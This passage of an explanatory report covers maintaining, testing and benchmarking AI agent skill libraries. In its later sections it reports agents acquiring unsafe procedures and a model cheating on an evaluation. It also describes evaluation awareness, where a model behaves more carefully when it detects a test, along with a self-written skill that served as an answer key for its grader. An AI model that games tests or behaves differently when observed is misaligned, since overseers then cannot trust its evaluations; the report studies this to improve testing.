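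Waiting for 30 tasks gives much better decisions. If the system reverses a change when success falls more than 20 points below the usual 90%, it will almost never reverse a harmless edit, and it will catch the drop to 60% about 82% of the time. But the user will have experienced about 12 failures by then. If a sandbox is available, running the old and new versions on the same saved tasks would give similar evidence without exposing the user to those failures.

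### Repairing a skill after it fails

Going back to an earlier version doesn't help if the world has changed, because the earlier version may be just as outdated. The skill then needs to be repaired.

Fang and colleagues compared three ways for Memp to update its stored procedures as the agent works through a series of tasks. The first adds a procedure from every run, and the second adds one only from successful runs. The third revises a procedure when a run that used it fails, by giving the model the procedure and the record of the failure. Revision did best, and by the last group of tasks it was 0.7 points ahead of the next-best method and had saved 14 more steps.

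The paper also describes removing obsolete procedures, but none of the three methods tests removal by itself. All three rely on the benchmark to report whether a task succeeded, and an office agent usually has no such report to rely on. Because Memp revises a procedure in place, a maintainer can undo a bad revision only with a saved copy of the earlier version.

*SkillDroid* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead records a new version of a skill that often fails. After a model completes a task in an Android app, such as setting an alarm, the system saves the taps and text entries as a template and replays them for later requests, with little or no help from the model. If a replay breaks down, the model takes over and the system counts a failure. Once failures exceed 50% of a skill's uses, the model does the task from scratch at the next matching request, and the system saves that run as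 a new version, up to a limit of three versions.

In a trial of 150 requests, SkillDroid succeeded 85.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the same model without saved skills. Three skills crossed the 50% limit, including one for alarms that had worked 40% of the time and one for notes that had worked 33%. All three then worked every time, but this result is based on only a handful of runs, since the trial had about ten requests for each type of task.

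The paper also reports that all 79 replays succeeded, but this count excludes 29 requests in which the replay failed and the model took over. Replays therefore completed the task in 79 of 108 attempts, or 73%. The model completed 22 of the other 29.

A limit based on a skill's whole history also reacts slowly to drift. If a skill has succeeded 50 times and an app update then breaks it completely, it has to fail 51 times before failures exceed half of its uses. A rule based on recent uses would react sooner, but it would have to count more than three uses to avoid the false reversals described above.

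### Retiring a skill that the model no longer needs

A skill can also become unnecessary. A newer model might read European dates correctly without instructions, and the skill would then only take up space and compete with other skills for selection. Developers can check by running the agent with and without the skill, and retire the skill if the results are about the same.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, show that this test confuses two very different situations.

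| Without the skill | With the skill | Gain | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Large | The skill works, so keep it |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | About zero | The model can manage alone, so retire the skill |
| Fails | Fails | About zero | Neither the model nor the skill is good enough, so repair the skill |

A model wrote tasks for 1,251 public skills, designed to require each skill's content without revealing it. Four models then attempted the tasks with and without the skills. For Qwen3.6-27B, a published rule that retires a skill when the gain is within 0.10 of zero removed 57.5% of the skills in the last row. A maintainer following the rule would have recorded that the model had these abilities, although it had failed both with and without the skills.

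Wang and colleagues instead test the model without the skill. They retire the skill if the model scores at least 0.8 and at least one other model does better with the skill than without it. The second condition guards against tasks that are too easy. Nearly half of the high scores came from tasks where the skill helped no other model, so those scores gave little evidence about whether the skill was still needed.

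Judging a rule by the same scores that define the three groups favours the new rule, so the researchers also made each decision using one task and checked it on another. The new rule did better in this test. It wrongly removed four of the 29 skills that should have stayed for repair, while the published rule removed 13. Deleting skills according to any of the rules caused no detectable loss on SkillsBench, so it remains uncertain how much choosing the wrong rule matters in practice.

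The decision also depends on the model. For 37% of the skills, at least two of the four models produced opposite verdicts. If the firm retires its date instructions after an upgrade and later moves to a cheaper model, it may need them again. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend retiring a skill for one model at a time and keeping it in storage. A retired skill produces no further results, so the agent's later work would not correct a mistaken retirement.

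### How often to retest

Testing a skill before every use gives the earliest warning but adds time to each use. Suppose a retest takes one minute and something breaks the skill about once in 200 uses. If a failure takes 20 minutes to fix and someone notices it at once, testing every time saves an average of 20/200 = 0.1 minutes per use, much less than the minute the test takes. If a failure takes four hours to fix, testing saves 240/200 = 1.2 minutes per use, so it is just worthwhile. Both figures assume that the test catches every break.

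Testing saves more time when failures are silent. If nobody notices the 20-minute failure until it has happened ten times, the saving rises to one minute per use, which is how long the test takes.

Testing more often also produces more false alarms. Suppose a skill is tested at every use and breaks about once in 200 uses. If the test wrongly fails a working skill 1% of the time, there will be about two false alarms for each real break. An agent that rewrote a skill after every failed test would mostly be rewriting skills that worked. If the false alarms come from chance, repeating a failed test before acting on it would prevent many of these mistakes.

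Retesting a skill only after a change takes fewer tests, but it depends on knowing that something has changed. An online service may not announce an update, and SkillGuard's live check missed almost half of the drifted skills. Regular tests can catch some of the drifted skills that are missed. If a skill is equally likely to break on any day, the next monthly test will come about 15 days after the break on average.

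A sensible policy would combine these methods according to risk. A skill that looks up exchange rates may need only a test after known changes and another each month. A payment skill should also check the payee and amount before every payment, since a single error can be expensive. The invoice skill carries a risk between these two. It could list the files to be moved each time and ask a person to approve the list only if it looks unusual, for example if it contains far more files than last month's.

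### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring an earlier version of a skill changes only what the agent does from then on. If a faulty skill emailed a client's invoices to the wrong company, the email stays in that company's inbox after the rollback. If the skill deleted a file, the firm needs a backup to recover it, separate from the skill's version history. A payment may be recoverable, but only if the bank or the recipient cooperates.

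By then, the error may also have spread to other work. If the firm has already filed a tax return that leaves out wrongly archived invoices, restoring the previous version of the invoice skill won't correct the archive or the return.

To repair such damage, the firm needs to know which runs used the faulty version and what they changed. If the log records the skill's version and each file's old and new location, someone can move the invoices back and recalculate the totals. The agent can also make its actions easier to reverse by moving files to a recycle folder instead of deleting them, saving emails as drafts, or holding payments until the end of the day. If nobody can reverse an action, the check has to come before the skill acts.

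## How do skill tests relate to benchmarks and evaluations of whole agents?

An admission test determines whether one skill enters the library. A benchmark estimates how well an agent performs on a fixed set of tasks, and its score depends on the model, the harness and the library together. Both can use the same sandbox and the same kind of verifier, but a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

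A useful skill can leave a benchmark score almost unchanged. Suppose the invoice skill raises an agent's success on archiving tasks from 50% to 90%, and five of a benchmark's 500 tasks involve archiving. The expected gain is two tasks, or 0.4 percentage points. If the agent solves about half the tasks, its score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gain this small would be hard to distinguish from chance.

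A high benchmark score is also weak evidence about any particular skill. The agent might solve 90% of the tasks without opening the invoice skill, or a strong model might correct the skill's mistakes as it works. The score can rise while a faulty skill stays in the library, because the firm switched to a better model.

### What SkillsBench measures

Some benchmarks come closer to an admission test because they run each task with and without skills. Each task in *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes with written instructions, data in a container, a set of curated skills, a reference solution and a program that checks the result. In the first version, from February 2026, seven combinations of model and harness solved an average of 24.3% of 84 tasks without the skills and 40.6% with them. The skills lowered the success rate on 16 tasks.

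The updated *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with three runs per task in each condition. With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, but the gains ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. With the same skills, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in the Claude Code harness and 11.1 in OpenHands.

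In the updated version, 13 of the 87 tasks got worse. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four fewer successes. Chance could explain many of these drops, but Li and colleagues also found plausible causes when they compared individual runs, such as skills that recommended a heavier method than the task needed, or a tool that the agent could not debug. A maintainer deciding whether to keep one of these skills would need more runs with it, because the average gain across 87 tasks does not show whether that particular skill helps.

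The average gain also depends on how the researchers chose the tasks and skills. They rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference and took skills from the top quarter by quality. The benchmark's skills scored 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, while public skills averaged 6.2. The gain would probably be smaller for a typical skill on a typical task.

*SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the February version, points out that the benchmark's rules prohibit skills that contain details of a specific task, but that contributors wrote skills alongside their tasks. One skill for comparing hedge funds' holdings had a script for exactly the two quarters in its task. The largest gain in any field, 51.9 points in healthcare, came from only two tasks. The critique also notes that the benchmark supplies the right skills for each task, whereas an agent in ordinary use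 has to find them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* found that adapting retrieved skills to the current request recovers much of the performance lost in that harder situation, provided the skills are reasonably relevant.

Even two scores on SkillsBench may not be comparable, because they may come from different versions of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used version 1.1, which has 87 tasks. An earlier paper used a version with 86 tasks, and the two versions share only 79. Some of the shared tasks also had new instructions, skills or environments in version 1.1.

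### Skills written before any attempt

Both versions of SkillsBench also tested skills that agents wrote for themselves. In the February version, which produced the 1.3-point loss mentioned earlier, the agent wrote down useful procedures before starting the task. In the updated version, one agent read the task and wrote skills without solving it, then a fresh agent attempted the task in a separate session with only those skills. Success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills in the three combinations tested.

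Bad advice explains only part of this loss. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the second agent never opened or mentioned the new skills, so their content could not have affected the result. In another task, writing the skill used up the time the agent needed to solve the problem.

Some of the skills contained serious errors. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres and converted the measurements, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. However, the researchers later changed that task's verifier to also accept answers based on millimetres, so some of the recorded failures may not be real.

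The clearest success was also misleading, because the agent had written its website-repair skill inside the same environment that the verifier would grade. The skill named the faulty components and listed every page element that the verifier would check. It would have easily passed a test on that task, even though it was closer to an answer key than to a reusable procedure.

Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026) object in *SkillEvolBench* that the agents in these experiments wrote their skills before they had attempted the task or received any feedback. Most of the systems in earlier sections save a procedure after it has worked. The weak result for self-written skills in SkillsBench therefore doesn't show that agents cannot learn useful skills from experience.

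### Skills formed from experience

SkillEvolBench has 180 tasks in 30 families of six, and the tasks in a family share an underlying procedure. The agent first attempts three tasks from a family. After an attempt, a model can use a summary of the run and the verifier's feedback to write or revise a skill. The researchers then freeze the skill library and give the agent the family's other three tasks, which are harder. The first hides the need for the skill in a broader request, the second offers a shortcut that would pass a shallow check, and the third requires several skills.

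The table shows the average success of ten models on these harder tasks, calculated from the paper's results.

| What the agent could use | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No skills | 34.7% |
| Skills written before any attempt | 32.1% |
| Skills from experience, revised only after failures | 32.1% |
| Skills from experience, updated after every attempt | 35.1% |
| Records of its earlier runs on similar tasks | 37.6% |

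The records did best, although the agent had to work out which parts still applied. Lei and colleagues conclude that turning a run into a skill discards details that would have helped later. This fits Memp's results on household tasks, where GPT-4o did better with full records than with shorter scripts.

The differences are small, though. Each average covers 900 attempts, and the percentages for individual models are consistent with a single run per task. The advantage of records over no skills is about 26 successes, and the advantage of the frequently updated skills is about four.

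Retesting a skill on its original tasks can mislead. When Claude Opus 4.6 used skills drawn from experience and revised only after failures, its success rate on the learning tasks rose from 38.9% to 48.9%, or nine more tasks out of 90. On 90 new tasks, its success rate fell from 37.8% to 32.2%, or five fewer. An admission test that used only the learning tasks would have favoured this skill library.

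SkillEvolBench does not show whether a better admission test would have helped. The model that writes the skills sees the verifier's feedback on earlier runs, but the procedure does not try a new skill on other tasks before adding it.

### Transfer to other tasks, roles and models

A skill can also fail to transfer because different people use it for different purposes. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTER, a benchmark of 382 office and technical tasks across six professional roles and 22 skills. For example, a project manager may need a PDF skill to summarise a report for executives, while a data scientist needs it to extract figures for analysis.

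The researchers improved the PDF skill separately on project managers' tasks and on data scientists' tasks. When each role used its own version, performance rose by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 points for data scientists, but when each used the other's version, performance fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Each version could therefore have passed an admission test for its own role and failed one for the other role.

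In a comparison of five methods for improving skills, a skill's gain on the tasks used for learning was similarly a poor guide to its usefulness on new tasks. All five methods used the same small model on PDF, spreadsheet and presentation skills. With a narrow range of experience, one method, EvoSkill, raised the share of checks passed by 14.9 points on the learning tasks but lowered it by 2.7 points on new ones. With more varied experience, another method, Hermes, gained only 3.7 points on the learning tasks but 18.0 on new ones. Varied experience did not help every method, since EvoSkill's score on new tasks fell by 3.9 points with it.

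Skills transferred better between models when they were based on runs by several models. These skills reached 73.1% accuracy on test tasks, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on one model's runs. Seeing several models' runs may help the model that writes a skill separate the general procedure from one model's habits.

AFTER also reports that skills raised complete success by an average of 2.8 points before any learning. That figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers tested a hand-written and a model-written version of each skill and used the better-scoring version in the average. Selecting the higher score favors versions that did well by chance (the optimizer's curse). The benchmark also assigns skills to tasks in advance, so it does not test whether an agent can find the right one.

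### What to report about an agent that learns

A benchmark score for an agent with a changing skill library is hard to interpret without information about the library and how the agent built it.

| What to fix or report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, harness and benchmark | A change in any of them can move the score when the skills stay the same |
| A snapshot of the library | Others can repeat the test and see which skills the agent had |
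| A baseline with an empty library | The difference shows what the saved skills contributed |
| Separate tasks for learning, admission and final scoring | Skills can fit the tasks that shaped or selected them |
| Several runs per task | One run cannot separate a small gain from chance |
| The cost of writing, testing and using skills | A small gain may not justify the expense |
| Whether learning continues during the test | The agent at the end may differ from the one that started |

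AFTER uses half the tasks for each role and skill to develop the skill, a quarter to choose between versions, and the last quarter for the final score. The researchers should use the last quarter only after making their final choice, because repeated use would make its scores a less reliable measure of performance on new tasks, as with any validation set.

Splitting tasks at random may not be enough. If invoices from the same German supplier appear in all three groups, a skill tailored to that supplier's layout will score well throughout. Putting each supplier in only one group would test whether the skill works with a new supplier. AFTER similarly keeps a whole professional role out of the learning tasks.

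AFTER's software provides the snapshot by storing each skill version with a link to its predecessor and keeping named lists of the versions active at a given time. Rejected edits stay in the history but are not used. A later evaluator can therefore reconstruct the library that was scored, even after the agent has changed its skills.

SkillEvolBench's results are a reason to compare a skill with the agent's own records as well as with an empty library, because a skill could beat the empty library and still be worse than the saved record of the run it came from. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a wider comparison that tests agents with no skills, with a hand-picked skill, and with an installed library from which they must choose, each with and without memory from earlier work.

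The cost of learning and testing skills should include failed candidates as well as accepted skills. If this costs $50 and the accepted skills save 10 cents per task, the firm breaks even after 500 tasks. In SkillEvolBench, fixed curated skills added about 8 cents per attempted task and lowered success on new tasks by 2.4 points. On one AFTER task, however, an improved skill cut Claude's token use by 62% compared with the hand-written version, not counting the tokens spent improving it.

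An evaluator can freeze the skill library before the final test to measure one version of the agent, or let learning continue to measure how well the agent adapts over a series of tasks. If learning continues, the order of the tasks affects the result. For instance, an agent that solves 50% of the first 100 tasks and 70% of the next 100 scores 60% overall, but that score doesn't describe the agent at either the start or the end. Reporting the two halves separately would show the change, although the evaluator should also vary the task order in case the later tasks were easier.

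### A small test set for one skill

Most developers cannot build a benchmark for every skill. OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* describes a smaller approach for its coding agent, Codex. It recommends testing each skill with 10 to 20 requests and checking whether the task succeeds, the agent follows the intended steps, the result has the right style, and the agent avoids wasted work.

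The guide's example is a skill that sets up a small web application. Its test requests check both when the agent chooses the skill and what it does afterwards. One request names the skill, another describes the job without naming it, and a third adds distracting details. A fourth asks for a change to an existing application, which should not trigger the skill. Similarly, the agent should use the invoice skill for "archive the old invoices" but not for "how many invoices did we archive?"

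The developer records each run and uses a program to check facts such as whether a required file exists. A model then inspects the finished project without changing it and fills in a fixed form about its structure and style. As the skill matures, the developer can add checks for unwanted files, rising token use or requests for broader permissions. Any failure that someone fixes by hand should become a new test.

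This is a practical way to catch regressions, but it gives limited evidence for deciding whether to admit a skill. After 20 runs without a failure on representative requests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 14%. The example also has no runs without the skill, so it can show that the agent follows the skill but not that the skill improves the result. One of its sample checks looks for an installation command in the log and passes once the command starts, even if the installation fails. A later check that builds the application would catch that failure.

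### When a safety evaluation expires

A safety evaluation of a whole agent also applies only to the skill library the agent had when it was tested. Suppose a firm tests an agent with no saved skills and finds that it always checks the payee before a payment. A month later, the agent saves a faster payment procedure that skips the check. The model and its original instructions are the same, but the earlier result no longer describes what the agent will do. Experiments on misevolution found that agents can acquire unsafe tools this way during ordinary work.

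Ding and colleagues explain that if an agent keeps skills and other state, an earlier task can change how it responds to a harmless request. If the agent instead forgets everything after each task, a designer can reason about one task at a time: the request is harmless, the agent has permission to use its tools, and nothing remains afterwards.

Removing a skill can matter as much as adding one. A cheaper model might check the payee only because a skill includes that step, and retiring that skill would bring back the risk. Adding an unrelated skill can also matter if the agent starts choosing it over the safer one.

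Testing every possible library in advance is impractical, because even 20 skills can be combined into more than a million different libraries. A firm could instead record which version of the library each safety result applies to, and rerun a small set of whole-agent tests whenever the library changes. It could repeat the full evaluation when a skill gains access to money, passwords or private data, or after many small changes. A new payment skill would still need its own admission test, but that test would not replace testing how the agent chooses among all its skills.

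Ordinary task scores can also miss problems in the stored state. The Always-On Evaluation Protocol, proposed by Ding and colleagues, scores how an agent changes its stored state and recovers from mistakes, as well as the quality of its answers. Its first version, AOEP-v0, specifies a record of events and snapshots of the state. An evaluator could apply the idea to the invoice skill as follows:

1. The agent saves the skill with permission to use one folder.
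2. The firm withdraws that permission.
3. The firm finds that the skill misreads European dates and asks the agent to restore an earlier version.
4. The evaluator checks whether the permission is gone, whether the faulty version is out of use, and whether the records identify the invoices it moved.

An agent could answer every question about invoices correctly and still fail the last step because it kept no record of which version moved which file. The protocol's principles include carrying deletions through to derived records and keeping stored information from spreading beyond its intended use. So far, the protocol is a proposal with a pilot that illustrates which necessary records current memory software does not expose. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about how often agents cause harm.

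### Does the agent recognise the test?

All these evaluations rely on an agent behaving in a test roughly as it would in ordinary work. It might behave differently if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A sandbox may contain obvious clues, such as invented company names, an almost empty folder or a password file that nobody would keep there. If the model takes more care because of them, a skill may look safer than it is.

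In 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, which shows that a current model can act on the fact that it is being scored. The finding doesn't establish how often models recognise a test from less obvious clues, or whether they behave more safely when they do.

The risk of admitting a skill that behaves differently outside the sandbox depends on the kind of skill. The invoice program runs the same code in a sandbox and in the firm's real folder, unless its author added a check that detects the sandbox. A model interprets a written skill on every run, and it could follow the instructions differently depending on whether it takes the situation to be a test or real use.

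Paired runs remove only part of the problem. If awareness of being tested changes the agent's results by the same amount with and without the skill, the difference between the two runs remains accurate. But suppose an agent makes an unauthorised payment in 2% of ordinary tasks without a skill and in 10% with it. If the agent becomes cautious during tests and the rate falls to 1% in both conditions, the paired test will show no harm from the skill.

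The results from SkillsBench, SkillEvolBench and AFTER cannot show whether this happens, because they compare agents only under test conditions, so its effect on skill admission is still an open question. A tester could investigate by giving the agent the same work in two sandboxes, one with realistic names and files and the other clearly labelled as a test. If the skill's effect differs between them, the clues have influenced the result. If it does not, the agent may still have recognised both as tests, so a supervised trial on real work would be a useful further check.
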